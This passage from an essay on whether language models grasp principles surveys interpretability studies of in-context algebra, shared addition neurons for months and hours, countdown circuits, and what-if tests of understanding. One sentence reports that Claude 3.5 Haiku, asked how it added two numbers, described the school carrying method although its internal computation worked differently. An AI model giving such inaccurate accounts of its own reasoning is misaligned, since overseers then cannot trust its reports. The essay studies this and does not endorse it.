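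- **Identity recognition.** The fact rk = r shows that k leaves other elements unchanged, so dk must be d. One attention head raises the scores of both letters in the question, and another lowers the score of the letter that the prompt has shown to be the identity. The other letter wins.
- **Cancellation.** In a group, combining r with different elements always gives different results. The results d, m and r are already taken, so rm can only be k. The network keeps track of which letters belong to the same group and rules out those that the known facts exclude.

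Todd and colleagues confirmed these methods with causal tests. When they shifted the network's activations in a direction associated with identity questions, the network answered with one of the question's own letters in 99.2 per cent of 5,000 prompts where that was wrong. When they also planted a false fact that made the first letter look like the identity, the network gave the second letter 96.1 per cent of the time. To test cancellation, they patched the part of the activations that represents which letters belong to the group from one prompt into another. The network then gave the answer that the mixture implied in 99.8 per cent of cases.

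This is better evidence of a principle than an induction head provides, because the answer k had never followed rm in the prompt. The network got it from a law that holds in every group. It also applied cancellation to quasigroups, although it had never trained on one. In a quasigroup's table, each symbol occurs exactly once in every row and column, but the other laws of groups need not hold. With about 50 facts, the network was 100 per cent accurate on questions that cancellation alone could settle.

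The model got at most half of the general quasigroup questions right and scored near zero on tables with no laws. These scores are weaker evidence of inability than they seem, because nothing in the prompt determines a missing entry in a table without laws, and some of the quasigroup questions may also have had no determinate answer.

The trouble with associativity is more serious. Groups obey the law (xy)z = x(yz), which lets a person chain facts together. For example, since d = rr,

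$$dd = (rr)d = r(rd) = rm = k.$$

When a question needed such a chain, the network got about 60 per cent right with 50 facts and only 40 per cent with 200. Associativity is part of the definition of a group, so a student with this gap would not fully understand the subject.

The copying head also applied a rule where it doesn't hold. On a clock, rd and dr are always equal, so the head can answer one by copying the answer to the other. For the symmetries of a square, turning and then flipping can give a different result from flipping and then turning, but the head still copied. In groups where order matters, the letter it ranked highest was right for only 32.5 per cent of the questions where the reversed fact was available. A reader makes a similar mistake by expecting the theorem about sums of two squares to hold for sums of three.

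Variety in training helped here, as it did in *Learning to grok*. Networks whose prompts mixed more groups generalised sooner and usually better, even though their training task was harder. A network can manage a few rules by memorising them, but a method for finding the rules becomes more useful as their number grows.

### The same ability in language models

Researchers trained all these networks on tasks designed to require inference from examples. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looks for similar mechanisms in Llama3-70B, a general-purpose model. In the prompt "sun tree sun, cup road cup, ink door", for example, the rule is that the third word repeats the first, so the answer is "ink".

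Yang and colleagues describe a mechanism with three stages. Heads in the early layers convert words into variables, so that "sun tree sun" becomes something like A B A. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern as an induction head would, but with variables instead of words. Heads in the later layers then look up the word that the predicted variable stands for. If the predicted variable is A, and A currently stands for "ink", the model outputs "ink". Copying is therefore one step in a procedure that can apply to words the pattern has never contained.

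Different mechanisms can produce the same ability. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that transformers trained from scratch on such a task also develop heads that infer the rule in terms of variables, but they apply it to the new words by rotating the activations.

Language models can also combine a rule from the prompt with something they already know. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) used prompts such as "1 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 5, 3 + 3 =", where the answer is 7. The model performs ordinary addition, and several attention heads each supply part of the extra "+1". The paper calls this function induction because the heads carry over an operation from the examples rather than a token, as an induction head would.

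### Crystallised and fluid understanding

Beckmann and Queloz borrow their distinction between crystallised and fluid understanding from psychology. There, crystallised intelligence is the use of learned knowledge and practised skills, and fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying much on earlier learning. The grokked addition circuit is crystallised because training fixed it, whereas fluid understanding requires finding a new principle while the model is in use.

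In-context learning falls between the two. The network that did algebra inferred from the prompt which letter was the identity, but it had learned during training to look for one. Similarly, the networks in *Learning to grok* could infer new values of a and b but could not have inferred a rule that multiplies x by y. How fluid such a system is depends on the range of rules it can infer, and a good test needs rules that its training did not prepare it for.

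The ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, are the best-known attempt at such a test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. In an example from Beckmann and Queloz, blue pixels fall until they hit a red one. ARC-AGI-2 is a later version, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player must discover the goal as well as the rules. People can solve all of these puzzles and games.

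Beckmann and Queloz wrote that language models typically have more difficulty than people in discovering principles in this way. Results published up to November 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, have made that judgement out of date.

| Model | Date of result (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
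| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The best models now solve nearly everything in all three tests. Inkling 2 Small solves most of the grid puzzles but almost none of the games, which shows that a model can have one of these abilities without another.

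ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one run Astra, one of these models, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. It therefore wasn't succeeding by trying everything. Astra scored at most 62.7 per cent when it could keep only the notes it wrote from one move to the next, and up to 99.9 per cent when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning. The fluid understanding, if that is what it is, therefore belongs to the model together with its accumulated reasoning. The scores don't show which circuits were involved.

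The models may have practised on so many puzzles that they now recognise each new one as a familiar type, much as the networks with few training rules did. Efficient play doesn't rule this out, because a person who had played hundreds of such games would also be quick. But a person who can pick up the rules of almost any new game after wide practice has learned something general, and we would normally say that she understands each game once she plays it well. As ARC Prize points out, the games have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, so success in them is weaker evidence about how the models would handle open-ended problems.

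### What this means for Hills's similar cases

The evidence for Hills's ability 4, drawing the right conclusion in a similar case, is now much stronger than held-out sums could provide. Networks drew correct conclusions with coefficients, symbols and whole groups that were new to them, and the best language models did so in unfamiliar games. The small networks still handle only one family of rules, and the failures with associativity and the order of symmetries show that they grasp even that family only partly. Hills also assumes that someone states the reason, whereas these systems had to work it out from examples, which is if anything harder.

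Ability 6, supplying the right reason in a similar case, involves going from facts back to reasons, and so does working out a rule from examples. But the networks of He and colleagues and of Todd and colleagues don't supply a reason. They only output the next answer, and modular regression gives the right answer without identifying the rule.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) comes closer, with a small network that has to output the rule. The network receives one worked example with two hidden operations, and a further number to which it must apply the second operation. If the operations were addition and multiplication, the example might be 2, 3, 4 and the result 20. The network would have to output (2 + 3) × 4 = 20 and then, given 6, calculate 5 × 6 = 30. Gray actually used seven operations on binary numbers, such as AND and OR, and kept one of the 49 ordered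 pairs of operations out of training each time.

On the held-out pairs that Gray examined in detail, the network did better than every method that predicts by similarity to training examples, none of which exceeded 18.2 per cent. When Gray changed the numbers in an example to fit a different second operation, the network named the new operation in 77 to 100 per cent of cases and usually left the first one unchanged. This is a limited form of ability 6, because the network chooses its reasons from a list of seven.

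Large models that reason in writing have no such list. Astra recorded the mechanics of unfamiliar games in its notes as logical rules, using a shorthand it invented as it played. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 5 wrote its own equations for reflections. The best evidence for ability 6 therefore comes from models that write down the rules they find, while the evidence for ability 4 also comes from small networks whose circuits researchers have reverse-engineered.

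## One circuit used in unrelated contexts

Two pupils know that 6 + 8 is 14, that six months after August is February, and that four hours after 18:00 it is 22:00. One has learned a separate method for sums, months and hours. The other has noticed that all three involve adding, and uses a single method. An exam on these subjects can't distinguish the pupils, even if all the questions are new, because each of the first pupil's methods may work throughout its own subject. But most people would say that only the second pupil sees what the subjects have in common, and would expect her to cope better with a new one, such as the floors of a building.

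Researchers can look inside a model for circuit reuse, where the same components do the same job in tasks that look different on the surface. Such reuse counts directly towards understanding on Wilkenfeld's account, and it gives an ability theorist reason to expect the model can apply a principle widely.

### A hundred dispositions or twenty states

The philosopher Gareth Evans (1981), in *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge*, devised an example that separates the two possibilities. His example is a language with ten names and ten predicates, in which every sentence consists of one name and one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If the name a stands for John and the predicate F means "is bald", then Fa means that John is bald.

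A speaker who understands the whole language might have 100 separate dispositions, one for each sentence. Another might have 20 states, one for each word. Understanding any one sentence would involve two of these states, and each state would contribute to understanding ten sentences. Both speakers give the right meaning for every sentence, so we can't distinguish them by asking what the sentences mean.

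Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, describes two kinds of evidence that could show whether a speaker has one state per word or a separate disposition for each sentence. The first comes from how speakers learn. If they have met "John is bald" and "Harry is happy" but never "John is happy", speakers with one state per word will understand the new sentence straight away, while those with separate dispositions will still have to learn it. The second comes from what speakers lose. If a speaker with one state per word stops understanding "John is bald" through illness or forgetfulness, they will tend to lose the other sentences about John or about baldness too.

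Wright agrees that such findings would be significant. They would support the claim that a single state lies behind all ten sentences about John, but he argues that someone could accept this claim and still deny that the state carries the information that a stands for John. A list of the 100 meanings, with a note of which ones share a cause, would be enough to account for the findings. Similarly, evidence that two tasks share a part is weaker than evidence about what the part contributes to each.

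### Davies's common cause

Martin Davies developed Evans's suggestion into a more general condition. As Heal (1994) summarises it, a person tacitly knows a theory if there is evidence that each proposition in the theory has its own element inside the person, which plays a causal role. In a later paper about neural networks, Davies asked whether inputs and outputs that follow a common pattern also have a common cause inside the system.

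Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies this condition to language models. She imagines a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It might answer three differently worded questions about the Eiffel Tower through one shared component, or have memorised each wording separately. Intervening on the network can distinguish these cases, because altering a shared component should change all three answers, whereas altering one memorised connection should change only one. The intervention should also leave answers about the Brandenburg Gate unchanged, since otherwise it has just damaged the network.

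Davies denied that neural networks could meet his conditions. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so he thought no fixed property could trigger the same process each time. Budding replies that similar representations are enough if they lead to the same process. Her evidence is an experiment in which researchers edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model, to change the location it gave for a landmark. The edit usually carried over to paraphrases and usually left unrelated facts unchanged.

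Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Other researchers later found that edits in different places worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the fact. Budding also leaves open whether tacit knowledge deserves to be called knowledge, since someone can have it without the concepts needed to state the rule.

The network that adds modulo 113 meets Davies's condition within its own task, because the same few circles produce the answers to all its sums. Reuse across subjects is more demanding, because the common cause has to operate on inputs as different as "6 + 8" and "six months after August".

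### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, on questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as what month is six months after August and what day is three days after Friday. They also gave it ordinary sums of numbers up to 100.

The model got 97 per cent of the ordinary sums right. When the step was no longer than one full cycle, such as twelve months, it got 82 per cent of the month questions right, 92 per cent of the weekday questions and 97 per cent of the hour questions. With longer steps, these scores fell to between 45 and 51 per cent.

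Feucht and colleagues found that the model gets from August to February by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converting 14 into February. Earlier research had found that the model represents months on a circle, which suggested that it might instead turn this circle by six places, much as the small network turns circles with 113 marks.

The model's mistakes fit this account. Over the full range of questions, it got every month question right when the answer fell within the same year, but only 55 per cent right when the answer passed December. On a circle, going from December to January is a step like any other. The corresponding figures were 100 and 61 per cent for hours, and 95 and 65 per cent for weekdays.

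#### Patching between sums and months

The main evidence comes from patching in both directions. For each task, the researchers identified the small part of the model's activations that carried the answer, then swapped only that part between prompts.

In one direction, they copied this part from the sum "6 + 8 =" into a question about months. If the model handles months as numbers, it should answer "February" whatever the question. The model gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, it gave the predicted answer about as often as it answers such questions correctly without intervention.

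The researchers also copied in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum. The model then tended to output 14, the number it had apparently calculated on the way to February. This worked in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The model never responded with the name of a month. Questions with the same answer also gave different numbers if their sums differed, so that March could come out as 3 or 15, which shows that the researchers had copied the sum and not the month.

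This method also shows where some of the mistakes come from. When asked what month is twenty months after October, the model gave the wrong month, but patching the same activity into a sum produced 30, which is 20 + 10. Patching produced the correct sum for 63 per cent of the month questions that the model got wrong. In these cases, the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month. From its answers alone, it would have seemed unable to do the addition.

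#### Twenty-eight neurons

The addition takes place mainly in the MLP of the model's layer 18. Feucht and colleagues traced most of the computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the MLP's neurons. Each group of these neurons computes where the total falls in a cycle of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 18 + 4, one group detects that the total is even, another that it is 2 more than a multiple of 5, and another that it is 2 more than a multiple of 10. The outputs of all the groups together identify the total as 22.

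The small network also combined several circles, but Llama's cycles suit decimal numbers, and it uses them even for months and weekdays, where cycles of 12 and 7 would seem more natural. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had already found that Llama-3.1-8B and two other models represent numbers with cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a component that grows steadily with the number. They concluded that all three models add by combining rotations.

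Feucht and colleagues applied the same selection rule to each task to find out which neurons the tasks share. The rule selected 28 neurons for sums, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All the neurons selected for hours, months and weekdays were among the 28 for sums, except one for hours.

The researchers then switched off the 28 neurons. In a separate test, they switched off all the other neurons in the same MLP and kept only these 28. The table shows accuracy in per cent, for steps of up to one cycle. (The intact model scored slightly lower on hours and sums here than in the first test.)

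| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 0.5 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |

The experiment deliberately produced Evans's evidence from loss. Damaging a tiny part of the model impaired all four abilities at once, as expected if they have a common cause. However, accuracy stayed well above chance, so other parts of the model can perform some of the computation. The study provides no evidence from learning, because Feucht and colleagues examined an already trained model and could not see whether learning to add had helped it with months.

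Weekdays fit the account less well. The patching results made sense only if the model numbered Monday as 5 rather than 1, but another experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues are confident that the model uses the addition neurons for weekdays, but they don't claim to understand how it numbers the days.

#### What the model reuses

The shared procedure performs ordinary addition. The model wraps around the end of the year in a later step, and the researchers did not work out how. It might subtract 12 from 14, or it might have learned that 14 goes with February. Accuracy falls sharply past December, which suggests that this step is less reliable than the addition.

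Feucht and colleagues also tested the model on explicit modular arithmetic, with questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?" It did badly for most moduli, including 7, 12 and 24. Even when they restricted the totals to the range that occurs in the questions about months, weekdays and hours, it did worse than on those questions. The model can therefore often give the month that comes six months after August without being able to solve the same problem in mathematical terms. This is the opposite of the usual complaint about rote learners, which is that they can recite a rule but not apply it.

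Many people can also work out when a nine-month lease ends without ever having heard of a modulus. But someone who understood modular addition as a general principle would recognise it both in the lease problem and in a sum stated with a modulus. These results are good evidence that Llama applies addition across subjects, but much weaker evidence that it applies the principle of wrapping round.

In one respect, Llama comes closer to a textbook explanation than the network that adds modulo 113, because it computes the ordinary sum. Someone explaining why six months after August is February would probably say that August is the eighth month, 8 + 6 is 14, and 14 is 2 more than 12. The first part of this explanation, up to the sum of 14, corresponds to something that helps cause the model's answer.

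A circuit that works in many contexts is useful only when the rest of the model activates it, and whether that happens also depends heavily on wording. The model answered 81 per cent of the month questions correctly in their standard form, but only 19 per cent when the question was about a pregnant woman who would give birth in a certain number of months.

### Addition in texts that are not sums

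*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used parts of an addition mechanism where no one had asked for a calculation. The researchers described the model's workings in terms of features, which are patterns of activity that they could label by the inputs that activated them.

To work out 36 + 59, Claude follows two paths in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, using features that respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60 to place the total near 92. The other works out the last digit. One of its features responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and supports totals that end in 5. Together the paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead described the school method of carrying a 1.

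The researchers then looked for ordinary texts that activated the feature for 6 and 9. One was a list of scientific references in which the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Another was a table of astronomical observations, in which the model could predict when an observation ended from its starting time and the usual duration. Neither text contained a plus sign or an instruction to add. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction shifted towards the corresponding digit.

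As with Newman's hang-glider, the hard part is recognising that the new case falls under the principle. A model that treats a journal reference as an addition problem has passed a harder test than one that correctly answers a new sum, because the format of the text gives no sign that addition is needed.

On the other hand, the reused part is small. A feature that connects 6 and 9 with 5 resembles a single entry in a memorised addition table. This needn't count against understanding, since most adults also know such sums by heart. But the model may be applying a widely useful fact, while the principle of addition lies in how such facts work together with the estimate of size. Evans's example is similar. A speaker needs a rule for combining names and predicates, but Evans counted 20 states for words and no separate state for the rule.

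### Counting down to an ending

Language models also reuse circuits outside arithmetic. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, studied how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger relative of the model in the months experiment, keeps track of how much it has left to write. They began with requests such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". When the requested length was below eleven words, nearly all of the model's sentences had exactly that length. At 24 words, the typical error was still less than four words.

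The researchers traced this ability to three attention heads in one layer. The heads compare the current position with the target length. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, another towards the middle and the third at the end. Their combined output peaks just before the last word.

The same heads also work when the prompt contains no explicit target. If a prompt contains two random strings of 40 characters, the model predicts that a third string will end at about 40. Dunefsky and colleagues took prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and replaced the activity at the end of the first two strings with activity from prompts with much shorter strings. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. This shows that the model uses a target length carried by the activity at the end of each earlier string.

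They also compared how the model represents a target length in three kinds of text: requests for sentences, random strings and DNA sequences. For each length in one kind of text, they found the length in another with the most similar activity. The matching lengths lay close to a straight line, with $r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The slope of the line gives the conversion between units, such as words and characters. The model therefore appears to have a common scale for lengths measured in different units. The comparison is only correlational, although the experiment with shorter strings supports it for one kind of text.

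To find further uses, the researchers built probes from the output of the heads and ran them on thousands of samples of ordinary text and conversations. The probes responded near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, cells in text tables, lines of haiku and certain codes that are always 64 characters long. For the tweets, the model would first have to identify the text as a tweet from its style, and then apply the maximum length of a tweet.

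These examples are varied, but the researchers selected them by hand and did not intervene in them. The heads may be active near the end of a tweet without affecting what the model predicts. The evidence for reuse is strong for sentences and repeated strings but only suggestive for tweets and haiku.

Counting down also differs from grasping the reason for a fact, because it is a practical skill that many tasks require. A typist who senses the end of a line and a poet who senses the end of a verse may rely on the same skill without understanding anything about typewriters or poetry. How much a shared circuit contributes to understanding depends on what it does as well as how many tasks use it.

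### When a circuit fails to carry over

If shared circuits explain why a model can apply what it has learned, models with less sharing should generalise worse. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on 13 language models in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave each model 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, first in digits and then in English, Spanish and Italian words.

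A person who can work out 44 + 22 can also work out "forty-four plus twenty-two". Median accuracy for these models, which range from very small to medium-sized, fell from 87 per cent in digits to 36 per cent in English words, 18 per cent in Spanish and 7 per cent in Italian.

For each format, the researchers identified the 1 per cent of MLP units that contributed most to the model's answers. They then measured how far two such sets overlap:

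$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{units in both sets}}{\text{units in at least one set}}.$$

The average overlap with the set for digits was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the units in each set also belong to the other. Two sets chosen at random would share about one unit in a hundred. The three languages rank in the same order for accuracy.

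Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate. The correlation across models was 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result could be due to chance with only 13 models. The models also differ in size and training, and either could increase both overlap and accuracy, so these correlations don't show that overlap improves accuracy.

The results for individual problems avoid this difficulty because they compare problems within the same model. Nearly every model relied more on its circuit for digits when it got a verbal problem right than when it got one wrong. The typical correlation between reliance on the circuit and correctness was about 0.38 in English and 0.3 in Spanish and Italian. These correlations are moderate, and one of 0.38 accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation. In one model analysed more closely, uncertainty about the next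 word predicted correct answers as well as reliance on the circuit did in English, and better in Spanish and Italian.

De Varda and colleagues confirmed with actual patching that the circuit had more influence on problems the models got right. When a model hardly used the circuit for digits on a verbal problem, it almost always got the problem wrong. When it did use the circuit, it was more likely to be right but still often failed.

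Wright's objection to Evans applies with some force here. De Varda and colleagues note that they identified units that two formats share but did not determine what those units compute. The units might add, or they might do something else that addition requires, such as preparing to output a number. The experiments on months provide better evidence, because the researchers predicted a specific answer from the content they transferred. If the shared neurons had only a general role in answering questions, there would be no reason for 6 + 8 to produce February.

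### Orbits without gravity

Evans's evidence from learning requires a different experiment, in which researchers teach a model something new and see whether it uses what it has already learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues did this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) with a transformer they had trained to predict the paths of planets.

The example has a well-known precedent. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses and could predict them very accurately, but he couldn't explain why they had this shape. Isaac Newton later derived Kepler's results from general laws of motion and from the law of gravitation,

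$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $F$ is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The same laws also apply to problems that have nothing to do with planets.

Vafa and colleagues simulated many solar systems with Newton's laws and trained the transformer on the planets' positions over time. It learned to predict orbits accurately, including in solar systems it had never seen, so it passed the test of held-out cases.

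They then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a small set of new examples, to predict the force on a planet at each point of its path. A model that already represented the forces, or the quantities that determine them, should need only a few examples to do this well, but this model's predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit the predicted forces. The resulting formula looked nothing like Newton's law, and it changed with the portion of the data they examined. They conclude that the model had learned separate rules of thumb.

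*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, notes that the failure persists with training sets of up to 20 billion tokens, and tries to explain why. A shortage of examples is therefore unlikely to be the only cause.

The force experiment is one case of a more general test. The researchers first specify which inputs are in the same state. In Othello, for example, two different lists of moves can lead to the same position. They then invent a simple task, such as labelling each position 0 or 1 at random, train the model on a few labelled examples, and look at its answers for the rest. Over many such tasks, they measure two things:

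$$\text{respecting states} = P\big(m(x) = m(x') \mid \text{same state}\big),$$

$$\text{distinguishing states} = P\big(m(x) \neq m(x') \mid \text{different states}\big).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two inputs, and $m(x)$ is the fine-tuned model's answer to $x$. Both measures are necessary because a model that always gives the same answer would score perfectly on the first.

Networks that had learned to predict legal Othello moves did poorly on this test. Their answers depended mostly on which moves were legal next, so they tended to treat different positions alike if the same moves were available in both. Yet Othello-GPT had relied on an internal representation of the whole board to predict moves. Evidently, a network can use a detailed representation for the task it trained on without using it when it learns another. Vafa and colleagues also found that models that scored better on their test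 did better when fine-tuned on new tasks that depend on the state.

Failing to recover Newton's law in the orbit experiment doesn't by itself show that the model lacked a principle sufficient for its task. Predicting orbits doesn't require forces, and Kepler, who predicted them successfully, would also have failed a test on Newton's law. The model might have found a different principle, but that wouldn't explain why its implied law changed from one portion of the data to another, since someone using a single alternative principle would have been wrong in a consistent way.

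The orbit model and the language model that adds months may differ because their training rewarded different things. A language model is trained on many texts containing numbers, dates and times, and a shared procedure for addition helps with all of them. The orbit model had only one task, so it gained nothing from a representation that other tasks could use. Similarly, networks learned to infer rules from prompts only when they were trained on many different rules. A model may not learn a compact principle that fits the data if it can predict the data without it.

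### From shared parts to a grasped principle

Reuse is good evidence that a procedure doesn't depend on the details of one subject. If the same neurons add hours, months and plain numbers, their contribution can't depend on anything peculiar to months. The procedure is also more likely to work in an untested subject, provided the model classifies that subject as suitable. Reuse across subjects is stronger evidence of Hills's ability 4, drawing the right conclusion in a similar case, than success with new sums, because the cases differ more.

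But a shared procedure is not enough for understanding. The calculator, calendar and alarm clock on a phone may all use the same hardware to add, and few people would say that the phone understands addition. Engineers connected these programs to the hardware, whereas Llama's training produced the connections without anyone planning them. That difference matters if understanding depends on how a system came to have its abilities, but it doesn't affect what the finished system can do. An ability theorist would object instead that the phone has too few abilities, since it can't even tell whether a problem calls for addition.

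A model can also reuse a procedure too widely. The network that solved algebra problems used its copying head on several kinds of group, including some where copying gave wrong answers. A count of shared components would include this reuse too. To show that a system grasps a principle, one also has to show that it doesn't apply it where it doesn't hold, and none of the experiments on months, countdowns or number words tested this.

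Evans did not think the states in his example were beliefs, although the speaker used each one to interpret ten sentences. Wright explains why with the example of a rat that avoids a food because it once made the rat ill. A person who believes a food is poisonous can use that belief in any number of ways. She can avoid the food, keep it away from her family, give it to an enemy, or take tiny doses to build up resistance. The rat's state leads only to avoidance, though we might casually call it a belief that the food is poisonous. Similarly, a speaker's state for the name a serves only to interpret sentences that contain that name.

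On this view, the number of subjects a circuit works in matters less than the number of different things the system can do with the circuit's output. Llama's addition neurons work in four subjects, but in all four they do the same thing, which is add two numbers. Someone who understands how to add months can also say what month comes four months before July, or how many months there are from July to September. Feucht and colleagues mention both kinds of question but did not investigate them, so it is not known whether the 28 neurons help answer them.

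## Answering what-if questions

Someone who understands why six months after August is February can also say which month it would be after seven months, or if the year had only ten months. Some philosophers regard the ability to answer such what-if questions as the core of understanding. In arithmetic, the facts could hardly have been different, so it is less obvious which of these questions make sense.

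### From explanation to what-if questions

The idea comes mainly from the philosopher James Woodward's book on causal explanation, *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his view, an explanation shows what an outcome depends on, so people can work out what would have happened if those things had been different. A falling barometer is a good sign of a coming storm but doesn't explain it, because pushing the needle down by hand wouldn't cause a storm. The drop in air pressure does help to explain the storm, since the weather would have stayed calmer without it. Pushing the needle is an example of an intervention, a change that someone makes to one factor from outside to see whether the outcome changes with it.

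Woodward also uses what-if questions to define understanding. As Chen and colleagues explain, he thinks that grasping how things are connected means being able to answer these questions, which includes knowing which changes would make no difference. For example, a person who understands how a weight bounces on a spring knows that painting the weight red wouldn't change its rhythm.

Hills's fourth ability, drawing the right conclusion in a similar case, covers part of the ability to answer what-if questions, which she doesn't list separately. For example, "What would the answer be if the ordinary sum were 170?" is both a what-if question and a question about a similar case.

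### A benchmark for people and machines

Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, turn Woodward's view into a test. One of them is Henk de Regt, and the paper recasts his earlier test, seeing a theory's consequences without calculating, as answering what-if questions. It also adds two other abilities. A person or system understands a phenomenon to the degree that it:

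1. has a sufficiently complete representation of the phenomenon, which examiners test with what-questions;
2. can produce consistent explanations that fit the evidence, which they test with why-questions;
3. can draw a wide range of correct conclusions about how things would be under other circumstances, which they test with what-if questions.

For a weight on a spring, the time of one full bounce is

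$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{m}{k}},$$

where $m$ is the mass of the weight and $k$ is the stiffness of the spring. A what-question might ask how stiff the spring is, and a why-question why a heavier weight bounces more slowly. A what-if question might ask what would happen if the spring were four times as stiff. (The time would halve.) Barman and colleagues also suggest asking what would happen if the spring broke. The formula doesn't cover broken springs, so this question tests whether someone knows where the formula stops applying.

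Experts in each field would write the questions, weight them differently and try to keep the answers off the internet. They could also include questions that nobody can answer yet and grade them once scientists find the answers. How a system arrives at its answers would not affect its score. The paper doesn't score any models. In *Does AI understand what it produces?*, Middlebrooks reported in November 2025 that de Regt was still exploring how to measure understanding in people and AI on a common scale.

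Barman and colleagues consider the objection that what-if questions alone would be enough. They reply that without the easier questions, a system that can explain a phenomenon would score the same as one that knows nothing about it, if neither can reason about alternatives. They also assume that anyone who can answer what-if questions can answer why-questions too. This is plausible for people, but the network that adds modulo 113 gives the right answer when one of the numbers changes, even though it can't answer any why-question.

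### Three ways to change a sum

A what-if question about a spring can suppose that the spring was stiffer, but 55 + 71 is necessarily 126 in ordinary arithmetic. A what-if question about a sum must therefore change one of the numbers, change a convention such as the base or the modulus, or suppose that a truth of arithmetic is false. These three kinds of change place very different demands on the network, which adds modulo 113 and so gives 13 for 55 + 71.

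If the first number had been 56, the answer would have been 14. The circuit gives this answer because it turns by angles that depend on its inputs. But 56 + 71 is another entry in the same table, so a machine that stored all 12,769 answers would also give 14. Here, asking about a changed input adds nothing to an ordinary test on held-out sums.

If the numbers had wrapped round at 97, the answer would have been 126 − 97 = 29. The circuit can't work this out. It has no input for a modulus, and it doesn't store 113 in a single place where someone could swap in 97. Each of its frequencies is a multiple of 1/113 of a turn per step, so each circle returns to its starting point after 113 steps. The input and output weights both depend on this, so changing the modulus would mean changing both.

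By coincidence, 29 was one of the two highest-scoring wrong candidates for this sum, scoring 2.6 against 5.0 for the right answer. Its score is high because 97 steps end close to the starting point at three of the five frequencies, not because of any arithmetic modulo 97. If the modulus were 98, the right answer would be 28, which scores about −1.0.

Changing the modulus is a useful test because it distinguishes two rules that give the same answer on every input the network can receive. One rule is to add and then wrap at 113, and the other is to add and then wrap at the modulus, which happens to be 113. Practice or testing with sums modulo 113 can't show which rule a system follows. Someone who follows the second rule can answer the question about modulus 97 by replacing just one number.

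In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026; a different Barman) raise a more general form of this problem, which the philosopher Saul Kripke made famous. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Barman, Naim and Asher conclude that a finite set of right answers never establishes that a model has acquired a rule, even if the test includes unfamiliar cases. They recommend testing separately whether a model can form the general function behind a word problem and whether it can apply that function to new numbers.

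Taken strictly, Kripke's argument applies to people as much as to models, since everyone has done only finitely many sums. A tester can still get good evidence, though not proof, by choosing questions on which the most likely rival rules give different answers. A fixed modulus is a likely rival in this network because researchers have seen how its circles work, whereas few people would suspect a pupil of using quaddition instead of addition.

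### Supposing that arithmetic is false

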